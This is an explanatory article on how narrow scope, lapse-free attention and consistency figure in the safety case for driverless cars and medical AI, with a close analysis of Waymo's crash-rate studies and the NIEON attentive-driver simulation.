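# Narrow tasks and consistent behaviour as safety features of driving and medical AI

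## What "narrow" and "consistent" mean in a car or a medical device

Driverless cars and most medical AI programs are narrow systems, meaning their software performs one task, such as driving a taxi around a city or looking for one disease in photographs of the eye. Their makers often cite this narrowness as a reason to consider them safe, because engineers can thoroughly test software that does only one thing. The software also does not tire, drink or look at a phone, and it behaves the same way every day in every car or clinic that runs it.

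That argument combines three properties that a system can have separately. A system has a limited *scope* when its makers designed it for a bounded set of tasks and conditions. It has *lapse-free attention* when it monitors its task without distraction, fatigue or intoxication. It is *consistent* when it behaves alike from one occasion, or one copy, to the next. Conventional cruise control has one of the narrowest jobs in a car, holding a set speed, and does it very consistently, but it does not monitor the road. SAE International (2021), the engineering body whose J3016 document supplies most of the vocabulary of automated driving, notes that conventional cruise control does not respond to external events. It will hold 110 km/h even when there is a stationary lorry ahead. A system could also monitor the road without a break and have no limit on its scope, as would be the case at SAE International's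 Level 5, automated driving wherever a human could drive.

### Three meanings of consistency

*Repeatability* means giving the same output each time the same input comes in, and *stability* means giving similar outputs for inputs that differ only in ways that should not matter. Suppose a clinic runs one photograph of a patient's retina through a screening program a hundred times and gets "refer to a specialist" every time. A nurse then takes a second, slightly darker photograph of the same eye, and the program's answer is "no referral". The program is repeatable but not stable, and rerunning the first photograph would not have revealed the problem.

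A system can also be stable without being repeatable. A program that uses some random sampling to estimate a tumour's width might return 11.9 mm on one run and 12.1 mm on the next for the same scan. If it also returns close to 12 mm for a second scan of the same tumour, it is stable, which is probably more useful to a doctor than repeatability.

*Fleet uniformity* means that every copy of a system runs the same software and so behaves alike. Ten thousand copies of the unstable eye program, all on one version, are uniform, but each will go wrong on the same darker photograph. Two hospitals that run different versions of a good program lack uniformity, even if each version is repeatable and stable.

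A car can behave consistently and still do the wrong thing when circumstances change. *Safety Implications of transitioning through ODDs*, an article from the German applied-research organisation Fraunhofer, gives an example from the motorway. (An ODD is the set of conditions that engineers designed a driving system for.) German learner drivers memorise a rule called "Halber Tacho" (half the speedometer), which means keeping 50 metres behind the car in front at 100 km/h. When it starts to rain, people instinctively leave more room. An automated car keeps strictly to the safety model its engineers gave it, and it would be more dangerous if it drove the same way in the rain as before. If the engineers included a wet-road setting, the model switches to it, but the existing gap is then too short. Widening the gap takes time, and the car in front may brake hard in the meantime. Fraunhofer's researchers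 therefore derived two thresholds, one for the braking capacity the car must have and one for the time it may take to get back to a safe gap. These determine whether the car may continue or must break off the trip.

### How makers write the scope down

In driving, the written scope is called the *operational design domain*, or ODD. SAE International defines it as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function". These include limits on weather and other environmental conditions, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle made for a single military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

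This definition has its critics. Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, objects that SAE International never explains what an "operating condition" or a "restriction" is. Shakeri starts instead from the *operational domain*, meaning all the attributes of the surroundings in which vehicles drive, and treats an ODD as a subset of it. A finite list of statements then marks out the subset. Each statement compares one attribute with an allowed value:

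- road type = motorway
- pedestrians present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

Each statement is true or false at a time *t* and a position (*x*, *y*), and the vehicle is inside its ODD when all three are true. Such a list is useful because a computer can check it while the car is moving, but the check covers only the attributes that somebody put on the list.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the international standard numbered 34503, gives the list a common structure. Conditions fall under scenery (fixed things such as road types, junctions, signs and lane markings), environmental conditions (weather, light, dust, even data connections) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). Each heading divides further. A maker whose system copes only with light rain has to go down to that level and write "less than 2.5 mm an hour". Conditions may also depend on one another, as when a system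 may drive at 70 km/h in the dry but only 40 km/h in rain. With those figures, the ODD of an imaginary city taxi might read:

- Place: a mapped zone covering the city centre
- Roads: local and distributor roads, no motorways
- Exclusions: tram lanes and multi-storey car parks
- Weather: dry, or rain below 2.5 mm an hour; no snow
- Speed: up to 70 km/h in the dry, 40 km/h in rain
- Traffic and light: cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians, by day or night

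The list can be this short because, under ISO's rules, a broad entry such as a named zone covers everything within it unless the maker explicitly excludes something. The taxi's ODD therefore includes street markets, funeral processions and a fire hose lying across a junction, although none of them is listed.

ISO concedes that no practical ODD definition will be exhaustive. *OpenODD* is a project to develop a machine-readable ODD language, run by ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers. It explains that an ODD can be complete only relative to a chosen vocabulary. Engineers can include or exclude every attribute in that vocabulary, but the vocabulary can always grow. ASAM also warns against the common mistake of talking about the ODD as if it were the real world. The ODD describes what engineers intended the system to handle, and real streets will usually differ from it.

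Medical devices have an *intended use*, the maker's official statement of what a device does, for which patients and users, and in what setting. UK rules call it the "intended purpose". For the imaginary eye program, it might be to detect diabetic eye disease in adults with diabetes, from photographs that trained staff take in a general practice. The intended use defines a scope, as an ODD does, but different parties do the checking. ISO expects an automated car to compare the conditions around it with its ODD as it drives. A program that receives only a photograph may be unable to determine whether the patient is an adult or a child, so the clinic has to know the intended use and keep to it.

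Medical software may also contain a *locked model*, whose parameters (the numerical values set by training) do not change in use. A model that instead keeps learning from the patients it processes gradually departs from the version tested in the trial. Locking keeps the clinic and trial versions the same until the maker releases an update. It does not guarantee repeatability, since a language model with fixed parameters can still generate words partly at random. The patients and cameras can also change while the model stays the same.

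### What the human still has to do

An ODD describes where a driving system works, and SAE International's levels describe how much of the driving it does. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language explanation of J3016, treats the level and the ODD together as a promise by the developer to the public.

Level 2 is widely known as *driver assistance*, though SAE International reserves that label for Level 1 and calls Level 2 "partial driving automation". The system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human still counts as the driver and remains responsible. The human must watch the road and notice trouble without waiting for an alert.

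At Level 3, the system does the whole driving task inside its operational design domain. The human doesn't have to watch the road, but must be ready to take over on request or when the vehicle has clearly broken down. SAE International compares this to a fire alarm, which people respond to without having monitored it beforehand. A Level 3 system can keep driving for at least several seconds after it issues a request.

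At Level 4, the system drives within its ODD and brings the car to a safe stop if it cannot go on, so nobody in the car has to respond. Systems at Levels 3 to 5 are *automated driving systems*, meaning hardware and software that do the whole driving task without a human driver, at least under stated conditions. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (2025) bases its legal definition of an autonomous vehicle on these three levels.

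The levels assign roles. They do not grade safety or describe what people actually do. A driver who ignores the road with a Level 1 system engaged still has the role of driver. The new edition of J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has plainer one-line descriptions, such as "continual driver supervision necessary" for Level 2. SAE International notes in it that J3016 is not a safety standard.

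### When the system cannot go on

*Fallback* is what a system does when it cannot continue its task. SAE International treats driving and fallback as distinct functions and notes that being able to do one does not imply being able to do the other. At Level 3, the human is mainly responsible for fallback. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves where there is a clear shoulder, but they cannot guarantee this everywhere in their ODD. A Level 4 system must always be able to perform the fallback itself.

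A Level 4 fallback should bring the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable, stopped state, when the driving system cannot continue its trip. Depending on the failure and the surroundings, SAE International allows the car to switch on its hazard lights, move to the shoulder and summon help, or simply to stop in its lane. Despite the word "minimal", the definition requires only that the stop reduce the risk of a crash. It sets no threshold for how low that risk must be, and stopping can itself cause harm. A commentary on the term published by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) has the word "ambiguous" in its title.

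Many situations don't require a full retreat. In *remote assistance*, staff at a distance advise a driverless car when it requests help, while the car continues to do all the driving. In one of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle stops because something in its lane appears too large to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, recognises an empty bag and instructs the vehicle to proceed.

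The medical counterpart of fallback is *abstention*, in which a system declines to give an answer, for example because an image is too poor to read. This is easier than stopping a car, since nothing is moving and the patient can go to a human reader. But a patient who never returns for a second photograph goes untested. A program that abstains on difficult images will also look more accurate on the rest, so its accuracy is hard to interpret without its abstention rate.

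### The argument for narrowness

"Narrow frame provides safety" is the headline of Fraunhofer's *Operational Design Domain*, an introduction to the subject for engineers. Spelled out, the designers' argument has three premises:

1. Engineers can test a smaller scope more fully than a larger one.
2. A system with one job has no competing demands.
3. Behaviour that engineers have checked once holds for every copy.

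If all three premises hold, a narrow and consistent system should fail less often than a person or a more general machine doing the same job, and its failures should surprise its makers less. There are good reasons to accept each premise, but each rests on an assumption.

Restricting the ODD makes fuller testing possible partly because it leaves fewer combinations of conditions to test. Ten conditions that are each either present or absent, such as rain, darkness or cyclists, combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. Fixing four of them leaves 64 combinations, which a team could plausibly test one by one. This assumes that the list contains the conditions that matter. If it omits one, the real number of combinations doubles to 128, but the team still tests only 64. The argument also assumes that the system stays within the scope that the engineers tested. ISO wants tests inside the ODD, across its boundary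 and outside it, where a system should, for instance, refuse to engage. Fraunhofer holds that a predefined fallback can safely deal with a departure from the ODD "when reliably detected", so this protection depends on the system recognising that it has left the ODD.

The premise that a driving system has no competing demands is strongest when the system is compared with a human driver, who may have a phone to answer or a second shift to work. But it assumes that driving is a single task. SAE International divides driving into six subtasks, including steering, detecting objects, planning manoeuvres and signalling, and a Level 4 system must also monitor its own condition and carry out the fallback. Goals within the task can also conflict. For example, stopping short of an unclear object may block the vehicles behind. Constant monitoring helps only if the system recognises what it detects, because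 a camera can record a hazard in every frame while the software misclassifies it each time. The premise hardly applies at Level 2, where the safety design still relies on human attention, which can lapse.

By checking one version of the software, engineers can come close to knowing how every copy will behave, provided that the copies run that version on equivalent hardware in conditions like those of the test. No one could examine a thousand taxi drivers once and know how each will drive next year. But if the engineers miss a mistake, every copy will have it. The result can be *common-cause failure*, in which many units fail together because they share a fault or meet the same trigger.

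A made-up example shows why averages hide this. Suppose that 1,000 human drivers face the same awkward situation each day, and each has an independent 1% chance of mishandling it. About ten fail on a typical day, and seldom more than 20. If all 1,000 cars instead run identical software that mishandles 1% of such situations, the long-run average is still ten failures a day, but roughly 99 days in 100 have none and one has 1,000. The standard deviation of daily failures rises from about 3 to about 100. Ten stranded cars are a nuisance to a city, but 1,000 on the same day may leave no way through for an ambulance.

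### Three kinds of trouble

When a narrow system gets into difficulty, it matters how the situation stood to its scope.

Some situations are *out of scope*. SAE International describes a Level 3 motorway feature whose operational design domain requires clearly visible lane lines. If the lines are missing for a short stretch, the feature uses a digital map or follows the vehicle in front, but if they stay faded for longer, it prompts the human to take over. In a clinic, the equivalent would be a photograph of a child's eye submitted to a program designed for adults. Safety depends on whether a person or a system detects that the situation is out of scope, and on what happens next.

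Other situations are *unforeseen*, meaning that they fall inside the declared scope but nobody designed for them. In another of SAE International's examples, a Level 4 vehicle comes upon unannounced roadworks within its ODD. It signals that it cannot proceed, and a remote assistant gives it a new path around them. The designers had planned for the vehicle getting stuck, though not for these particular roadworks. This works only if the software detects that the vehicle is stuck. If it classifies the scene as something familiar, the vehicle drives on without calling for help. An eye program might likewise mistake a smear on the lens for a small haemorrhage and carry on without flagging a problem.

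A system can also *mishandle* a situation that its designers did provide for. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, is meant to work on bends, but it may fail to hold that distance in a curve, and the driver has to brake. SAE International does not count such a passing lapse as a "system failure" if it comes from an inherent limit of a Level 1 or 2 design, because the driver is there to catch it. A diagnostic system mishandles a case in the same way when it returns "no disease" for a clear photograph from an eligible patient who has the disease.

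Narrowing the scope should make mishandling rarer, since engineers can test each remaining situation more often. It removes some unforeseen situations, but never all of them. It also puts more situations out of scope, which helps only if the system, or the people using it, can tell where the scope ends.

The classification also depends on how the manufacturer writes the ODD. ISO leaves the boundary to the manufacturer's discretion, and it may include a time limit, such as two minutes of heavy rain. Adding "no roadworks" to the ODD changes roadworks from an unforeseen situation to an out-of-scope one without changing the driving software, but the car still has to respond when it reaches them.

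## Waymo's crash record, by type of crash

Waymo's driverless taxi service is the largest public test of whether a narrow, attentive system fails less often than people. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. Members of the public could first ride in its driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2020, then in San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a small scale, Austin in 2024. Its cars are Level 4 vehicles with nobody in the driver's seat, though they can send requests for advice to remote assistants. Other companies publish little or nothing about their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't work out their crash rates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, complains of this in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

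From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's operational design domain covered parts of these four cities and excluded freeways (motorways) on driverless trips. Waymo says on its safety page that its cities get no appreciable snow and that it designs its cars to keep to the speed limit. Within those limits, the cars drove by day and night among pedestrians, cyclists and ordinary traffic. Their task was narrow in location and road type, but much less narrow in what they could encounter on the street.

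### Counting comparable crashes

Companies that operate driverless cars report crashes under different rules from human drivers. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA has required these companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. Until June 2025, they had to report almost any physical contact, such as a car scraping its underside as it turned into a car park. Human drivers in California have to report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, and many don't report it even then. Over half of all American crashes, and about a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police.

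Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, IIHS's own study, dealt with the mismatch by reading the reports one at a time. They worked as follows:

1. They took the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 on all companies' Level 4 vehicles. Merging duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
2. They removed 239 incidents that happened off public roads, were not really crashes or occurred while a human was driving. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.
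3. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name. They answered "yes" for 80 and "maybe" for 79, and counted both.
4. Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no human driver. Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles.
5. For comparison, they took police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for human drivers in the same urban areas and years, again without freeways. This gave about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles.

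Waymo's rate is therefore 64 ÷ 49.96 = 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% lower.

Both rates count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's rate is like the second figure, because most of its crashes involve one of its own cars and somebody else's. Comparing it with a rate calculated the first way makes the fleet look about twice as dangerous as it is.

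The result depends mostly on the judgements made in the third step. The 736 incidents included 372 with driverless Waymos, so counting every contact would give 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate. Counting only the 25 definite "yes" cases would give 0.5. Neither would be a fair comparison. Teoh and colleagues could partly check their coding against the federal data, which recorded police involvement in 16% of the incidents they had coded "no", 42% of the "maybes" and 68% of the "yeses". The coding therefore matches police involvement to some extent, and it probably overstates the driverless cars' crash rate, since the records show police involvement in only some of the crashes the researchers counted.

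### Which crashes became rarer

The table gives Teoh and colleagues' results for the main crash types. A *rate ratio* is Waymo's rate divided by the human rate, so 1 means no difference and 0.5 means half as many crashes per mile. The 95% confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the counts. The "expected" column shows the human rate multiplied by Waymo's mileage.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
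|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 64 | 203 | 0.32 | 0.25–0.40 |
| Striking another car from behind* | 2 | 22 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being struck from behind* | 13 | 22 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Single-vehicle | 4 | 27 | 0.15 | 0.06–0.40 |
| T-bone or angle | 23 | 59 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

*Two-vehicle crashes only.

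The ratios for rear-ending another car, hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist rest on two, one and three Waymo crashes respectively. The evidence is strongest for rear-ending, because human drivers would have hit about 22 cars this way over the same distance, and even the top of the ratio's interval is far below 1. Waymo's one pedestrian crash, where human drivers would have had about four, could easily be luck. We can conclude almost nothing from the cyclist ratio, which is compatible with Waymo having less than half as many crashes as human drivers or nearly four times as many. There were no fatal crashes in the driverless miles, but human drivers would have had only about one, so we can't use deaths to distinguish Waymo from human drivers either.

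*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used the same federal reports but not mileage, so it could include other operators of automated driving systems (ADS). It compared each crash type's share of driverless crashes with its share of human crashes. For example, if single-vehicle crashes made up a tenth of human crashes but only a thirtieth of driverless ones, the mix would differ regardless of the total number of crashes. For single-vehicle crashes, the driverless share was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share, depending on how serious a crash had to be to count. For crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, it was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share.

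Jang used a language model to sort the crash descriptions, and its labels matched the coded crash types about three-quarters of the time. The single-vehicle result holds after correction for these errors, but the turning result is less secure. The operators write the descriptions, which could affect how anyone interprets them, including IIHS's researchers. Of 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car struck the other party, the model identified only seven. Jang therefore used the contact fields to determine who hit whom, and still found that driverless cars seldom ran into the car in front.

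The pattern also appeared before the driverless service grew to its present size. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), which covers 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, records no collisions, real or simulated, in which the Waymo car left the road, hit a fixed object or rolled over. It lists one simulated crash in which the Waymo car hit the back of another vehicle that had cut in and immediately braked.

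### San Francisco, Austin and the choice of benchmark

Waymo's advantage over human drivers varied widely between cities in Teoh and colleagues' data:

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

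Austin can be set aside. Waymo drove about half a million miles there and had two crashes, where the human rate predicts 1.9.

San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo's crash rate is somewhat higher there than in Phoenix, but more of the difference comes from the human rate, which is only about half as high as in Phoenix. Reporting rules may explain part of that lower human rate. Arizona requires police reports from $300 of damage, compared with $1,000 in California. In the San Francisco area, 53% of the recorded human crashes caused an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor Californian crashes are missing from the police files. Geography also affects the comparison, because the human figures cover a whole urbanised area that includes Oakland, while Waymo kept roughly to San Francisco itself.

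In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) examined 56.7 million driverless miles up to the end of January 2025. This was nearly the same driving that IIHS studied, but they handled location differently. They sorted crashes into eleven types and concentrated on those that caused an injury or set off an airbag, which are more likely to be reported. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at intersections was 96% lower than the human benchmark (interval 87% to 99%). Rates of single-vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and motorcycle injury crashes were also lower by statistically significant amounts, and no crash type had a significantly higher rate.

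Waymo updates the same comparison on its safety page, which reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026. Over that distance, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or death. The extra mileage makes the figures for individual crash types much more reliable. At the human rate, Waymo would expect 72 single-vehicle injury crashes, and its cars had two. For injury crashes involving pedestrians, the expected and actual figures are 93 and seven, for cyclists 65 and nine, and at intersections 404 and 15. Injury crashes in which one vehicle hit another from behind had the smallest percentage reduction of the types listed, with 169 expected and 88 recorded, and make up about half of all injury crashes involving Waymo's cars.

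These results look considerably better than IIHS's, partly because Waymo uses a higher human benchmark. For injury crashes in San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 per million miles and IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo divides the reported crash rate by 0.68 because, by a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The same adjustment raises IIHS's rates to about 2.0 in Phoenix and 2.5 in Los Angeles, almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks for those cities, but only to 1.9 in San Francisco. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location. Waymo weights county figures toward the streets where its cars drive most, which tend to be in dense districts where people crash more often per mile.

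The same choice may explain the disagreement over cyclists. Waymo's benchmark is 0.24 cyclist injury crashes per million miles, or roughly 0.16 without the correction for unreported crashes. IIHS's rate for all police-reported cyclist crashes is 0.05. Over 50 million miles, the first two rates give 12 and eight crashes, and the third gives between two and three. Waymo's weighting seems more sensible for a service that works in city centres, where there are more cyclists. But it makes the size of the improvement, especially in San Francisco, depend on a model of how dangerous particular streets are for human drivers.

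### Did attention cause the difference?

When IIHS announced the study, its president, David Harkey, said human drivers can be "impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". The breakdown by crash type fits that explanation quite well. A driver looking at a phone may run into the car ahead, and a drunk or sleeping driver may leave the road. These crashes fell most in IIHS's data. Staying attentive does much less to keep a Waymo from being hit from behind, and those crashes fell least among the types with enough cases to judge.

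The two rear-end rows also help rule out easier streets or an inflated human benchmark as the only source of Waymo's advantage. Human drivers strike and are struck equally often, because every two-car rear-end crash has one of each. If those explanations were enough, both kinds of crash should have fallen by about the same proportion, but Waymo's cars struck another vehicle twice and were struck 13 times. Traffic researchers call this comparison *quasi-induced exposure*. It uses how often a group is struck as a proxy for the amount and kind of driving the group does, so it doesn't require mileage data. Jang applied it to the more serious rear-end crashes of all driverless operators and found 0.12 strikes for every time a driverless car was struck, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.23.

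The method assumes that driverless cars do not cause other drivers to hit them. If a car brakes abruptly for a shadow and is hit from behind, the crash counts in its favour. Jang checked for this and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of rear-end crashes, against 65% for human-driven cars. This is mildly reassuring, but a car hit while braking hard would not count as stationary. Teoh and colleagues judged the Level 4 vehicle to be the main or possible main contributor in seven of 53 front-to-rear crashes across all companies. It was the striking vehicle in only three of the 53, so it may have caused at least four crashes without being the striking vehicle.

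Even a perfect count of who hit whom would not isolate the effect of attention. Waymo's cars may also leave more space behind other vehicles, and they are meant to obey speed limits, which human drivers often break. Their sensors cover several directions at once, so they can detect things that an alert person would miss. At an intersection, a car can avoid crashes by waiting for a larger gap in the traffic. All of these would reduce the same types of crash as constant attention would. To separate the effects, researchers would need to vary attention while holding the rest of the driving constant, which they can do in simulation but not with crash totals.

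#### Drunk drivers in the benchmark

The human crash rate includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving aggressively. Teoh and colleagues defend including them because the comparison is with how people actually drive, not how well they could. Sobriety is part of lapse-free attention, so its safety benefits should count as benefits of that attention. But a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver should expect a smaller safety gain than the headline figure.

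Time of day offers a partial test, because drunk driving is most common late at night. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues combined crash records with traffic data to calculate human crash rates by hour and weekday. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* reprints Waymo's account of the results. Human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are two to six times the general average, and Waymo does four times as large a share of its driving overnight as people do. Over 127 million miles, its cars had 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had at the same places and times. The hours between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. accounted for 189 of that difference.

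That leaves 170 avoided crashes in the other 16 hours, and Waymo's rate was lower in every period, so drunk drivers at night cannot account for the whole advantage. The figures don't show how much of it would remain if all the human drivers were sober, because nobody records how many miles drunk people drive.

A comparison with professional drivers would tell taxi passengers more of what they want to know. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted one for San Francisco, using the mileage that Uber's drivers had reported to the state. Test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as the Uber drivers, while Waymo's driverless pilot had a lower crash rate than the human benchmark. Waymo says public data on professional drivers are still too limited for comparisons across a wide range of outcomes.

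#### Empty cars, slow roads and new vehicles

Fewer people can be hurt when a driverless car crashes empty, and 31 of the 64 Waymos in IIHS's sample were empty. Jang estimates the effect from a broader set of driverless crashes. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes involving human-driven cars. When the driverless car had passengers, someone was hurt in 44% of crashes. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between 28% and 66%.

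Jang's 42% concerns how harmful a crash is once it has happened, and IIHS's 68% also counts crashes in which nobody was hurt, so the 42% can't be read as the share of Waymo's safety advantage that is illusory. Waymo adds that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes. That is a good reason to think empty cars explain only a small part of the fall in injury crashes per mile.

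Slower roads may explain part of the difference between Waymo's crash record and that of human drivers. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS data happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, although the limit was unknown for about a quarter of the human crashes. Low speeds leave more time to stop and make a collision less likely to be bad enough to report, but these streets are often crowded and have many junctions. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by speed limit, so they could not compare crash rates on roads with the same limit. Waymo's weighting by location indirectly accounts for some of this.

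Waymo's cars are also newer than most of the vehicles around them, and newer cars often have safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The best available check on the effect of vehicle age is a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference in claims, though the benchmark for newer vehicles does not include the most recent models.

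### What a crash count leaves out

These figures count only crashes, so they leave out a driverless car that stops in the road and blocks an ambulance, unless something hits it. Waymo correctly points out that its data include collisions with its stopped cars, but they don't measure the delays those cars cause. The San Francisco blackout, which left many cars requesting help at once, could therefore disrupt the city a great deal while adding almost nothing to the crash rate. Passing a stopped school bus, one of the errors behind Waymo's recalls, is also left out unless it leads to a crash.

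Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even when someone alleges that the car contributed. For example, if a van swerves around a stopped Waymo and hits a cyclist, Waymo does not count the crash. The rule is reasonable because police data on human drivers omit such vehicles too. But a system that tends to stop in awkward places could cause more of these crashes than a human driver would, and the comparison would not show it.

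The record is also hard to apply to the next version of the software. Waymo pools the crashes from its successive releases, as researchers usually do with vehicle safety technology, because dividing them up would leave too few to analyse. Its confidence intervals also rest on a Poisson model, which treats crashes as independent events. That is reasonable for most collisions in ordinary traffic, but not for a fault that a new release introduced into every car at once. Waymo's cars covered about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026 alone, going by the total of 170.7 million that Waymo gave for the end of 2025, so such a fault could affect many miles of driving before the pooled average moved much.

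## Simulating a driver who never looks away

To separate the effect of attention from everything else that Waymo's cars do differently, researchers need a driver who never looks away but is otherwise an ordinary human. No such person exists, so Waymo's NIEON model (for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict") simulates a sober human who is already looking at the danger when it arises. Waymo runs the model and its own driving system through the same simulated emergencies and compares the results.

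Removing drivers who were on the phone from human crash statistics doesn't leave only attentive drivers. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which drivers who weren't using a phone were more likely to be doing something else that distracted them. Removing phones would therefore prevent fewer crashes than a comparison with fully attentive drivers suggests.

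### When the clock starts

Older models give the driver a fixed reaction time, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprise. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons why this fails on real roads. First, people react faster when a situation is more urgent. Across experiments in which the car ahead braked, average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the initial time gap between the cars explained 88% of the variation. Second, it is often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. A driver may see a car on a side road several seconds before it fails to give way, but has no reason to brake on first seeing it.

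Engström and colleagues, who all worked at Waymo, measure response time from the moment the situation becomes surprising. When you follow another car towards a red light, you expect it to slow down, so its brake lights don't surprise you, and you slow down too without any emergency. If the same car brakes hard on an open road, its brake lights and its rapidly growing image contradict your belief that it will keep going. Evidence against that belief builds up until you abandon it, and if a crash is imminent, you brake or swerve.

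In NIEON, Waymo's researchers do part of this work by hand. For each type of conflict, they write down what a driver would expect at first and what surprising alternative could replace it. They also set rules for marking when the surprising evidence begins and ends. The time between those two points is the *ramp-up time*, and a statistical model fitted to human driving data converts it into a response time. NIEON therefore responds sooner to a car that lurches into its path than to one that drifts into it. It then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², or brakes and swerves, with limits taken mostly from what human drivers do in real near-crashes.

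Waymo's software drives the simulated car until a conflict begins, when NIEON takes over at the same speed and position. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish *conflict avoidance*, such as slowing down early or keeping a longer gap, from *collision avoidance*, the hard braking or swerving needed when a crash is imminent. If a simulated human approached a junction at 40 mph and Waymo's car approached at 30 mph, either the speed or the reaction could explain a difference in outcome. Using the same approach for both isolates the emergency response, but the comparison then can't show whether a careful person would have approached more slowly.

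Both drivers in this design watch the road constantly, so any difference in their performance comes from something other than attention, such as a quicker response by Waymo's system.

### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues applied the model to fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs its taxi service. Waymo first released the study in 2022, and SAE International published it in April 2026. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017, without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why. The researchers then replaced one of the original vehicles with a simulated Waymo. They replaced only cars and other light vehicles, on roads the taxi service could use, which left 72 crashes. In some of these they could replace either vehicle, so they simulated 91 roles.

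In 52 of the roles, the original driver had started the conflict, for instance by failing to give way. Waymo's software avoided all 52 crashes by not making the same mistake. In the other 39 roles, it had to respond to someone else's mistake. In three of these, it was hit from behind and could do nothing to prevent it. In 20 of the remaining 36, the software adjusted early enough to need no emergency manoeuvre. That left 16 conflicts in which to compare it with NIEON.

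| | Waymo's software | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| With pedestrians, cyclists or head-on, out of 7 | 7 | 7 |
| With vehicles at junctions, out of 9 | 5 | 3 |
| Fall in serious-injury risk, compared with the original crashes | 93% | 84% |

Waymo's software avoided every collision that NIEON avoided, plus two more. Two cases are too few to establish a difference, because even if the drivers were equally good, both cases would favour the same driver half the time. But the modelled injury risk was lower with Waymo's software in all six conflicts that ended in a collision for NIEON. If there were no real difference, all six would favour the same driver only about 3% of the time.

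However, all six conflicts involved another vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they are something like one finding repeated six times. Waymo's software did better mainly because it responded earlier. In three of the six, NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before the impact. This is fair evidence that Waymo's system reacts faster than a typical attentive human to this manoeuvre. We can't infer the same about pedestrians, because both drivers avoided every collision with them.

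We also can't treat the 84% as the share of risk that attention alone removes, because NIEON's result includes the benefit of Waymo's approach speed, which could be lower than the original driver's. In one case, using Waymo's speed made NIEON's crash slightly more dangerous than the real one, because the original driver had been travelling just below the speed limit and NIEON was travelling exactly at it. To isolate attention, researchers would have to put NIEON in the original driver's place at the original driver's speed, as Scanlon and colleagues suggest for a future study.

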